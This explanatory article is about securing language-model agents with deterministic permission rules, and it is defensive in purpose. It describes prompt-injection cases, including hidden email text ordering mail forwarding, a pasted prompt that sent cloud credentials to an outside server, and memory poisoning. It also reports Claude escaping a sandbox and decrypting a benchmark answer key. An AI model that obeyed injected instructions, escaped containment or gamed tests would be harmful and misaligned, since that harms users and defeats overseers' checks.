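# How far deterministic permissions can secure language-model systems

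## Language models, tools and rules enforced outside the model

A deterministic permission is a fixed rule that ordinary software applies outside a language model. It always gives the same answer to the same request. For example, a company might let an AI assistant send email only to addresses on the company's own domain. The program that sends the mail checks each recipient's address and rejects any outside that domain, whatever text the model produced.

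Rules of this kind became important when developers connected language models to tools. On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it requests actions, receives the results and continues until the task is done. These actions can include running commands, editing files, browsing websites and making payments. Agents' access has grown quickly. In May 2026, *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article by Anthropic about its Claude models, reported that the company's developers routinely worked with Claude having enough access to take down an internal service. A year earlier, the company would have refused to grant that access.

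Developers train the model to behave well, which makes it less likely to issue harmful requests, and restrict what the surrounding software will carry out, which limits the damage those requests can do.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks a language model to summarise this morning's mail and tell Priya when the review starts. The program around the model, which developers call the harness or scaffolding, combines the user's request with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool (one lists messages, one opens them and one sends them). The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments.

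The model then outputs a tool call, a structured request with the name of a tool and its arguments, in this case to open message 14. The model can act only by producing text like this, so the mailbox is still unchanged. The harness parses the text, looks up the tool, runs the matching function with the user's credentials and adds the contents of message 14 to the model's input. Then it runs the model again. The next output might be a call to the sending tool with Priya's address and a line about the review, and the one after that a summary for the user.

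After the model outputs a tool call, the harness can run it, refuse it and put an error message into the model's input, or hold it until a person approves. Deterministic permissions work at this point. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities and firms, uses "action boundary" to mean all the interfaces through which an agent reaches protected resources. Under the paper's definition, a prohibited request is not a security violation if the software blocks it before execution, even if the model was completely tricked and the request would have been disastrous.

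The permission check has to use the tool call itself, because a model that has mistaken an attacker's instruction for the user's may well describe the resulting email as a routine reply. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) specifies a checker that reads the concrete action and its arguments at the moment the action takes effect, and ignores the model's description of them.

### Where harmful requests come from

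Prompt injection is text in the model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose message 14 came from a stranger and contains, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to forward the last month of internal mail to an outside address. The user doesn't notice it, but the harness copies it into the model's input with the rest of the message. If the attack works, the model outputs the forwarding call as though the user had asked for it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 report on that model's safety tests, gives nearly the same example. It adds that the attacker doesn't need to target a particular person, because the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

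The weakness arises because a language model receives instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens. Other computer systems enforce a separation between the two. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and block the execution of anything in it, and a database can accept a user's input in a form that never runs as a command. Language models have no such separation. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, but the model's handling of those markers is learned rather than enforced, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that persistent attackers have kept getting past them.

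A blanket ban on following instructions from documents would not work either. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, which is outside text that changes what the agent does. They compare this with a program that loads new code while it runs. Being able to change behavior in this way is useful, but it also makes the system hard to secure.

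Harmful requests can come from attackers, from users or from the model itself. Anthropic distinguishes attacks from misuse by the user and from model misbehaviour, in which the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. As examples of misbehaviour, it reports that Claude has broken out of a sandbox (a confined environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach) to finish a task. It also reports that Claude has searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and has worked out which benchmark it was running on and decrypted the answer key. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding ways around a restriction, including ways that nobody thought to forbid.

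User misuse ranges from deliberate harm to running a destructive command that the user does not understand. It can also overlap with an attack by someone else. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the attacker's instructions came through the user, defences that look for departures from what the user wants had none to detect. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

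A rule enforced outside the model applies regardless of what caused a request. A bar on connections to unknown servers stops the credentials from leaving whether the request was caused by hidden text, a confused model or a careless employee. However, the rule blocks only the actions it specifies. If message 14 instructs the agent to tell Priya the wrong time for the review, the email goes out because the recipient is internal and the agent is using the right tool.

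### Terms from computer security

Operating systems have had a version of this problem for about half a century. They run untrusted programs and stay secure by checking each request a program makes instead of predicting how it will behave. The vocabulary for securing agents comes from that work, with the model treated as the untrusted program.

A policy is the set of rules that defines which actions and data flows a system allows. A reference monitor checks each requested action against the policy before the action runs. In the email example, the policy might be "internal recipients only", and the monitor might be a few lines of code that check the recipient before the sending tool runs.

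The trusted computing base consists of all the parts that must work correctly for the security guarantee to hold. Calling a part "trusted" does not imply that it is reliable, only that the guarantee depends on it. For an agent, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the base includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor. The model and most tools are outside it. Because a fault anywhere in the base would break the guarantee, engineers try to keep it small. They must also protect it from the model, just as the core of an operating system must safely handle any request from a hostile program.

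Complete mediation requires every route to a protected resource to pass through the check. Even a flawless monitor on the email tool does little to protect a secret if the agent can also send mail from the command line, or put the secret in the description of a calendar event and invite an outside guest. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the system should check each time rather than rely on an earlier approval, because the user or the level of trust may have changed.

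Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. To answer Priya, the agent needs to read today's mail and send one message to one person. Most least-privilege policies deny by default, so any action without explicit permission fails. In an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app, a malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by putting them in the web address of an invisible image. The position paper attributes this partly to excess privilege, because the app could contact any server whether or not the user's request called for it.

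### Why training gives a tendency

Developers reduce prompt injection by training models on examples of attacks and adding classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Anthropic writes that such measures influence what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it could do. Training makes harmful outputs less likely on inputs that resemble the training examples, but it gives no guarantee for every input, and the attacker chooses the input. Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. That failure rate might be respectable in ordinary engineering, but an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and exploit it repeatedly.

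Randomness is only part of the problem. Even if a developer configures a model to always produce the same output for the same input, an attacker can reword the email until the model produces a harmful output. A rule on recipients resists this attack because the rule does not depend on the email's wording.

Measured attack success rates have nevertheless fallen a long way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, one strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's May 2026 article gave rates on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark of about 0.1% for one attempt and 5 to 6% for 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures. By July Anthropic had retired that benchmark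 because, according to the Claude Opus 5 system card, its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Anthropic replaced it with Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, whose September version replays 1,804 attacks from public competitions across 37 scenarios.

| Model | Benchmark | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% (100) | The Decoder |
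| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | – | 5–6% (100) | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% (15) | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% (15) | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Indirect Prompt Injection | – | – | 9.2% (15) | Anthropic |

Results from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. In the September test, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from another company. Against most of the others, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts between 24% and 53% of the time.

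The columns for repeated attempts deserve more attention than the first one. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 4.7% and *n* at 100, that is about 99%, but Gray Swan measured 63% for Opus 4.5. The measured rate is probably lower because almost all attacks fail in some scenarios, while in others they succeed within a few attempts. An average over scenarios therefore understates the risk in the weak ones. Even a low success rate matters at scale, since an attack that works 0.1% of the time succeeds once on average across a thousand inboxes.

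Anthropic's coding tests show that a low attack success rate can rise sharply when only the attacker improves. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded against the same model in 90.93% of attempts, and at least once in every scenario. Probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, reduced the rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic reasonably calls this test highly permissive, since Shade trains on the same scenarios it attacks and real attackers seldom get 200 tries unnoticed. The 90% figure is therefore far too high as an estimate of everyday risk.

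Fable 5.1's result on the same test is more encouraging for the model-centred approach. The stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, but all of those successes were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which a separate safety classifier had diverted about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The 56.87% figure is still the relevant one for the product, because users get the whole system, including the older model. Gray Swan reportedly trained the original Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on new ones, so Fable 5.1's result may not hold against an attacker trained on Fable 5.1 itself.

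*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, reported that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Anthropic cites it for the point that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give false security, because a model may resist those attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

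Much of the research on defences outside the model relies on another benchmark, AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments, in which an agent uses tools to do work that an office assistant might do. The benchmark plants injections in the data that the tools return, each designed to achieve an attacker's goal, such as sending money or leaking a message. Each run shows whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Both results matter because an agent that refuses every task is perfectly secure but useless. A good score is evidence only about the attacks in the suite. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out in a comparison of evaluation methods that such a benchmark cannot establish what a system can contain when the model behaves arbitrarily badly.

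### Identical text from different authors

Benchmarks do not settle whether a much better model could close the gap completely. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt argue that, for one class of cases, no improvement in the model would be enough. They distinguish model-level from system-level information. Model-level information is what the language model represents or produces, including its token probabilities, its hidden states, its classification of a passage as instruction or data, and its refusals and plans. System-level information lies outside the model and includes who wrote each input, what the organisation's access rules permit each person to do, and which action is about to run. They use "principal" to mean a user or another agent that can author information.

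Their Proposition 1 concerns worst-case model behaviour. No deterministic defence that decides only from model-level information and the user's request, it states, can guarantee that an unauthorised action never goes through. The proof takes a few lines. Write *h* for everything in the model's input so far, *q* for the user's request and *a* for the requested action. The defence is then a function *f*(*h*, *q*) whose value is either "admit" or "refuse". Now compare two situations:

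- A document in the input comes from principal *u*, whom the access rules authorise for *a*.
- A document with exactly the same text comes from an adversary *v*, whom the rules do not authorise for *a*.

Since *h* and *q* are identical in both situations, *f* returns the same value in both. If the value is "admit", the defence lets through an unauthorised action when *v* is the author. If it is "refuse", the defence blocks an authorised action when *u* is the author. The correct decision depends on who wrote the document, which is not an input to *f*.

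Message 14 in the mailbox might read, "Please send the third-quarter figures to our auditors at the following address." This is an ordinary instruction if the finance director wrote it, but a stranger could write the same sentence. No reader, however intelligent, can tell from the sentence alone which of them wrote it.

The proposition is worded slightly more strongly than its proof supports. A defence that refuses everything does guarantee that no unauthorised action goes through, as the authors later acknowledge. The proof shows that a defence must either let through a forbidden action or block a permitted one. Randomising the decision does not help, because a rule that admits the action with probability *p* in both situations errs with probability *p* when the action is forbidden and 1 − *p* when it is permitted.

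The proof no longer applies if the harness writes the verified sender into the model's input, because the two inputs then differ. But the verified sender is system-level information that the harness had to obtain and protect from forgery, and the decision now depends on whether the model weighs it properly against the rest of the message. Once the harness has the verified sender, it can make the comparison itself. The argument covers only cases in which authorisation depends on who wrote the request. It does not apply to requests whose harm is evident from the text, where a model's reading may be the best available evidence. The same paper also proves that system-level information alone cannot select the useful action among several permitted ones.

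### The objection that robust models are enough

When attacks succeed only a tenth of a percent of the time, one could reasonably argue that a good model makes outside rules unnecessary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defends outside controls but acknowledges that they take engineering effort, slow the agent down and sometimes block legitimate work. It also acknowledges that model-level defences can cut successful attacks substantially. In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack in 110 scenarios succeeded against Fable 5.1 once the company turned on its full safeguards. These combine the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls, and both are learned models.

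The position paper replies that a model makes a poor sole security boundary for two reasons. First, the meaning of natural-language instructions depends on context, so authorisation that relies on the model's interpretation inherits any ambiguity in them. Second, the model's behaviour varies between runs and under small hostile changes to the input. Adding a second model as a guard helps less than it seems to, because an attacker can optimise one part of an attack against the agent and another against the guard, then combine them. The paper also conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade model-based separation of instructions from data. This conjecture extrapolates mainly from a decade of attacks on image classifiers and more recent attacks on language models. No attack succeeded on the requests Fable 5.1 answered itself, which is a small piece of evidence against the conjecture.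 Proposition 1 is a firmer basis for the paper's position, since it does not depend on whether attackers or trainers prevail.

If a developer narrows the set of permitted actions and leaves the enforcement unchanged, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked. A new model, however, isn't guaranteed to resist every attack that the previous one resisted. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5 on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark and against the original Shade, but worse against the stronger Shade, where the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 beat both.

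The objection therefore holds where an occasional failure is tolerable, such as a badly sorted inbox or a draft that someone will read before it goes out, but not where one successful attack would be a disaster or the attacker can easily retry. Few people in this debate propose relying on only one kind of defence. The position paper proposes that models do the planning and semantic reasoning while independent mechanisms authorise the protected actions, and Anthropic advises building the containment first and then steering the model's behaviour inside it. Some recent incidents support a separate worry, that capable agents will find holes in the containment itself.

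### What every guarantee depends on

A deterministic permission prevents an action, whatever the model outputs, if the policy forbids the action, the reference monitor refuses everything the policy forbids, and every route to the action passes through the monitor. No amount of training can guarantee this for every output. Real systems fail when one of the three conditions does not hold.

A monitor enforces the policy it is given, which may be wrong, for example because an administrator wrote it too loosely. More fundamentally, people state what they want in terms such as "do not share sensitive data", and no formal policy language has a ready-made definition of "sensitive". Someone has to translate these requests into formal rules, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists verifying such translations as an open research problem. Using a language model to translate the policy or to enforce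 it reintroduces the uncertainty that deterministic rules were meant to remove.

Monitors contain bugs like other software. Anthropic reports that across its products the standard isolation tools held, while the components its own engineers built around them failed. Complete mediation is harder to confirm than either of the other conditions because it covers every route, including those nobody has listed. It can also lapse without any change to the rules. Christodorescu and colleagues stress that a security assessment holds only for a given version of the trusted computing base, a set of request types and a policy written for them. A developer who adds a calendar tool to the email assistant changes the set of request types and has to redo the assessment.

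## Permission rules for tool calls and who writes them

A reference monitor can enforce only the rules it is given. For agents, most of these rules concern tool calls, and an administrator, the user or, increasingly, another language model has to write them.

### What a rule takes in and returns

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes one step of an agent's work as *e* = (*a*, *I*, *O*), where *a* is an action such as reading an email, *I* is its input and *O* is its output. A policy is a predicate π, a true-or-false function of the proposed step and the steps before it. The agent may take step *t* if π(*eₜ*) = 1.

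To evaluate the predicate, the monitor needs the tool's name, the arguments, the identity of the user the agent is acting for, and any state the rules depend on, such as how many messages the agent has already sent that day. Besides "allow" and "deny", many systems can return "ask", which holds the call until a person decides.

A blocked tool call need not end the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a permission system for tool calls, gives each rule a fallback that can stop the agent, notify the user, or return an error message to the model. By default, it returns the reason for the block and an instruction to continue the user's task by other means. Retries don't weaken a deterministic rule, since every new call faces the same check, but they do let a hijacked agent search for a call that the rule failed to cover.

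### Three ways to write a rule

Suppose the email assistant may write only to colleagues. In a slightly simplified version of Progent's notation, the rule is a single line:

```
allow send_email when recipient match "^[^@]+@corp\.example$"
```

The part in quotation marks is a regular expression, a pattern that the address must fit. Without the dollar sign, which marks the end of the address, the pattern would also accept a longer address that begins like a colleague's but uses a domain that an attacker could register. Conditions can also compare numbers or test whether a value is in a list. To check a call, Progent collects the rules for that tool, puts the "forbid" rules first and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule's conditions hold, it blocks the call.

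A policy function is ordinary code that returns the decision:

```
def send_email_policy(args, user, history):
    if args["recipient"] in contacts(user):
        return "allow"
    if history.count("send_email") >= 20:
        return "deny"
    return "ask"
```

The function can look up the user's contacts and count earlier messages, which the one-line rule can't do. But its code becomes part of the trusted computing base, and no general method can work out in advance every call an arbitrary program would allow.

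Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, is a compromise between the two. It describes a request by its principal (who is acting), action, resource and context:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"mail-assistant",
        action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.recipient like "*@corp.example" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.has_attachment };
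```

Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does, so the second rule here stops attachments even to colleagues. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a rule if evaluating it causes an error. Ignoring a "permit" rule is harmless, but ignoring a "forbid" rule can let through a request that the rule should have stopped.

Cedar's designers restricted the language so that software could analyse it. To compare two sets of rules, a compiler turns them into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying given conditions. The solver looks for a request that one set allows and the other does not. If none exists, the sets are equivalent. *Cedar* (2024) gives the example of an administrator who reorganises a policy and wants to be sure that nobody's permissions have changed. Testing can only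 compare the two versions on the requests someone thought to try.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) now sells this approach for agents. According to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against Cedar rules, which customers can write directly or generate from plain English. One rule in AWS's documentation lets a refund agent issue refunds under $500. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so ten refunds of $499 would each pass this rule unless the surrounding software tracked the total and supplied it as context. AWS has since added a language called Dogwood, which, according to its *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, can limit the rate, order and cumulative effect of calls.

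Shared limits are harder to enforce when several agents work at once. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates to two other agents, each with a limit of one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in an indivisible step before either purchase.

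### Paying an invoice and paying Joe

Xiang and colleagues examine a rule from CaMeL, a 2025 design that keeps untrusted text out of the agent's plan. The rule governs the money-transfer tool in the AgentDojo benchmark's simulated bank. It allows a transfer only if the user alone specified the recipient and the recipient has permission to see all the payment details. This stops a planted instruction from redirecting money to an attacker's account.

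Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a particular supplier's bill, and the emailed invoice is for $180. The account number is in the invoice rather than in the user's request, so the rule blocks a payment the user wanted.

In another case, the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet he bought at a certain shop. The user doesn't mention the price, so the agent looks it up. The bouquet cost $60, but an attacker has planted text on a page the agent reads, which makes the agent enter $600. The transfer goes through because the user named the recipient, Joe is allowed to see what he receives, and the rule doesn't restrict where the amount comes from. The user overpays by $540, although the attacker gains nothing unless Joe planted the text.

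The obvious repairs each fix one case and spoil another:

| Rule for sending money | $180 invoice | Joe, $60 | Joe, $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient must come from the user's request | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Recipient and amount must both come from the request | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Recipient may also come from an email the user named | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| As above, with a limit of $200 | Allows | Allows | Blocks |

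The last rule gets all three right only because of the particular amounts involved. It would let a planted price of $190 through and block a genuine bill for $900. It would also allow payment of a forged invoice if the attacker had taken over the supplier's email account. A limit is still useful because it caps the loss from one payment without anyone having to work out what the bouquet cost.

Rules can do better when a reliable record exists. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a policy system from Google, gives the example of a user who asks for a refund to the person who sent money last week. The policy makes the agent list the recent transactions first. It then permits a payment only to someone who sent money last week, and only for an amount that appears in that week's transactions. A rule fixed before the agent read the transactions could not have named the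 sender or the amount. For Joe's flowers, however, the only record of the price may be a web page that someone else controls.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that helps the agent choose among options the user has already permitted and information that proposes a new permission. If the user has authorised sending a report to a partner's contact person, the agent may use a company directory to find that person's name and address, say Alice's. A document that asks the agent to copy in Bob has no authority to add him as a recipient. By this standard, the agent may take the account number from the invoice if the request to pay the bill included permission to use it, but someone still has to decide whether it did.

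### Allowed commands with unexpected effects

A rule can also fail because it names something other than what the user cares about. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a code file made Claude Code read secrets such as API keys, which work like passwords for online services. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but not before running one common network command that could send the secrets out as part of its normal operation.

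The user wanted to keep secrets on the machine, but the rule named a command. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) notes that coding agents such as Claude Code typically match commands against text patterns. Many commands can have the same effect, and one command can have several effects depending on its arguments. Forbidding the leaky command would have stopped this attack, but it would not have shown that every other allowed command was safe.

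*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch a semantic gap. Conventional computers have layers, each with rules in its own terms. For example, the operating system controls which files a browser can write, and the browser controls which cookies it sends to a website. An agent turns a user's sentence directly into low-level commands, with no layer in between where "keep my passwords private" has a precise meaning.

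A restriction in a correct rule can also be lost before it reaches the service that carries out the action. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the user permits the agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then gives the agent a credential that lets it send any mail. The mail service checks the credential properly and delivers a message to Bob. Let *T* be the effects that the policy permits and *E* the effects that the running system makes possible, described in the same terms. An implementation is secure only if *E* ⊆ *T*, which fails here because *E* includes mail to Bob and *T* does not.

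To check this condition, Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with a description of the data it can read and send, the recipients it can reach and the changes it can make. The description has to stay up to date because a tool's effects can change while its name and arguments stay the same, for example if a document converter starts sending files to an outside service.

Another remedy is to have the agent write programs in a language that can't express the forbidden effect. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova give the example of an agent that compiles bibliographies and may include only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Their file-writing function accepts only values of type "Trusted", and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create such values. If the agent writes a program that invents an entry, the type checker rejects it before it runs. This rule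 matches the developer's intent much more closely than a list of commands could, but the developer has to build the library first.

### Why phone permissions are easier

Phones also run software that their owners don't fully trust. An Android app declares the permissions it may need in a file called a manifest. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2022) reproduces part of WhatsApp's manifest, which includes the camera and the internet. Android originally made users accept all of an app's permissions or none. Later versions let an app ask for permissions while it is running, and let the user grant a permission once or take it back. Many apps still request more permissions than they need.

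The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent's purpose isn't known in advance in this way, because the user sets the task in conversation and may change it along the way. A messaging app needs the camera for much the same reasons every day, but an assistant may need the payment tool for one request and have no legitimate reason to use it for the next.

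Often the user could not list the necessary permissions either. In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. The initial policy lets the agent read the source code and run tests. But the crash turns out to happen only in the live system, and the evidence is in a log file outside the permitted folders. Until the agent has read the log, nobody knows which other files it will need.

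In another example, from AgentDojo, the agent must invite a new colleague to Slack, a workplace chat service, and add her to the right channels. The details are in a message from Bob in Alice's inbox. The tightest policy would let the agent invite only that person and add her only to those channels, but nobody can write it without first reading Bob's message. According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy, so a fixed policy can do well on the benchmark and still be useless for debugging.

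### Rules that organisations and users write in advance

Some rules can stay the same for every task. A hospital can require an agent to check allergies before it orders medication, and a company can forbid all payments above a certain amount. Progent applies these general rules before task-specific ones, so a task-specific rule cannot allow a call that the organisation has forbidden.

Organisations usually write these rules in ordinary prose, and coding them by hand takes time. In an earlier study, Hong and colleagues wrote an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records, but coded only 23 of the rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to translate the same policy into Cedar, a policy language. Conventional software checked the result for syntax errors, unknown fields and contradictions, and a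 second model judged whether it kept the original meaning. Mondl and colleagues then added some rules taken from Hong and colleagues' code and replayed recorded runs from the MedAgentBench benchmark. The Cedar rules blocked 42 of 49 adversarial runs that had been recorded with the hand-coded safeguards in place. In the other seven, the agent never tried to change a record.

With the same safeguards in place, the rules also blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, which makes those figures less impressive. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, but did not test whether the agent could still do its job. A single rule refusing every change would have scored about as well. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before a change. These requirements may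 well be right for a hospital, but most of the recorded runs presumably lacked these steps. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch protections off entirely if the rules are too narrow.

Translation can also make rules too loose. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes policies in which "the assigned nurse" became any user with the role of nurse, and some that passed every syntax check but enforced nothing. When a model translated directly, it omitted the necessary condition from 60% of the policies that depended on ownership and 44% of those that depended on status.

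Users can write rules too, if the rules are simple enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action separately, and another relied on a model to review them. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

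Standing rules protected people least. The group using them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points fewer than the group with the model reviewer. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Most failures therefore involved decisions that people had left until they were asked, rather than overly permissive rules. The three conditions differed in several ways, so the study can't show which feature caused the difference in protection.

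### Rules that a model writes for each task

If the right permissions depend on the request, and users won't write them, a language model can draft a policy for each task. Sapien does this before the agent starts work. The model that writes the policy sees only the user's request and the tool documentation, so an attacker's email can't influence the policy. Software then checks each tool call against it.

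Sapien's policies describe permitted sequences of tool calls. They use regular-expression operators, with tool calls in place of letters, so a policy can require the agent to read the inbox before it sends a message, or allow it to search the web any number of times. A policy can also store the result of one call and compare it with the arguments of a later one, as in the refund example. The software tracks every position in the policy that the calls so far could have reached, and refuses a call that none of those positions permits.

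Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent, then checked whether each policy would permit any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. This test is harder than counting how often a particular model falls for an attack, so it gives better evidence of what the rules themselves prevent. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, while the agent completed nearly as many tasks as it did without restrictions. On Toolathlon, a simple list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many attacks. Even with the policies, 15–38% of the Toolathlon attacks remained possible for a fully hijacked agent.

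Sapien still relies partly on model judgement. Some of its rules depend on another model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, so those rules are not deterministic permissions. Because the policy is based on the user's request, a vague request produces a broad policy, and if the user names the wrong file to delete, Sapien has no basis for blocking the deletion.

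Progent also starts with a policy written from the user's request alone. In tests with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, this initial policy reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 2.5%. Models do not always identify the necessary permissions this well. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites AuthBench, a benchmark in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included ones they didn't.

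### Updating a policy from untrusted text

A policy fixed at the start can't cover the production log or the Slack invitation. The system has to update the policy using what the agent finds, some of which an attacker may have written. Xiang and colleagues criticised an early version of Progent for passing unfiltered tool results to the model that revised the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raised the same problem. If the model revising the policy reads an email and wrongly concludes that the task requires forwarding the inbox, it adds that permission and the monitor allows the attack.

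A later version of Progent adds a deterministic check on policy changes. When the model proposes a new policy, an SMT solver determines whether it allows any tool call that the old one did not. If it doesn't, the change takes effect automatically. If it does, the change is an expansion and needs approval. A misled model can therefore propose a harmful permission but cannot grant it. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

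In the main example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, who wants a summary of recent messages on Slack. The model proposes permission to read email and post to Slack, and this expansion goes to an approver. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the policy to permit messages only to that name. Later, the agent reads a planted email with an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model proposes permission to send email, the solver classifies this as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

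The guarantee is only that the agent stays within the last policy someone approved. In the example, that policy lets the agent post to anyone on Slack. If an attacker controlled the result of the name lookup, the model might narrow the policy to the attacker's Slack name instead of the user's. The solver would correctly accept this as a narrowing, because it can check that a policy has not grown but not that the remaining permission is the one the user wanted.

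With updates turned on, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.0% of the time. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so they don't measure the benefit of the solver's check. On AgentDojo, fewer attacks succeeded when every expansion was refused, and none succeeded with careful human review. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make. The attacks in both benchmarks are fixed texts that do not adapt to the defence.

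*ActGov* (2026) also has a model propose rules and a solver check them. The model learns from the tools' specifications, harmless runs that the rules blocked by mistake, and attacks that got through. The system adopts a revised policy only if the solver finds no way for the policy to violate fixed security conditions, which people still have to choose.

### Giving each argument an authorised source

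Several designs from 2026 restrict which source may supply each part of a tool call. *ToolFence* (2026) labels an argument as the user's if it appears word for word in the request, and otherwise records whether it came from a particular tool or from the model. The rules can then distinguish an address the user typed from one the agent found on a web page.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) takes the idea further with a system called IntentCap. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and then create one issue (a note about a problem or task) in a named GitHub repository. The PDFs may influence the text of the issue but should never determine which repository receives it. Hidden text in a PDF could lead the agent to use a different repository, and so could an innocent mistake, such as reading a table heading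 as the repository's name.

IntentCap divides the agent's information into the user's intent, workflow instructions, tool descriptions, and results from the running environment. Each field in a permission belongs to only one of these sources. A model proposes a short-lived permission, called a lease, and a deterministic checker confirms that every field comes from the right source. For the GitHub issue, the checker requires the repository's name to match a passage in the user's request. The lease covers one issue and expires after use.

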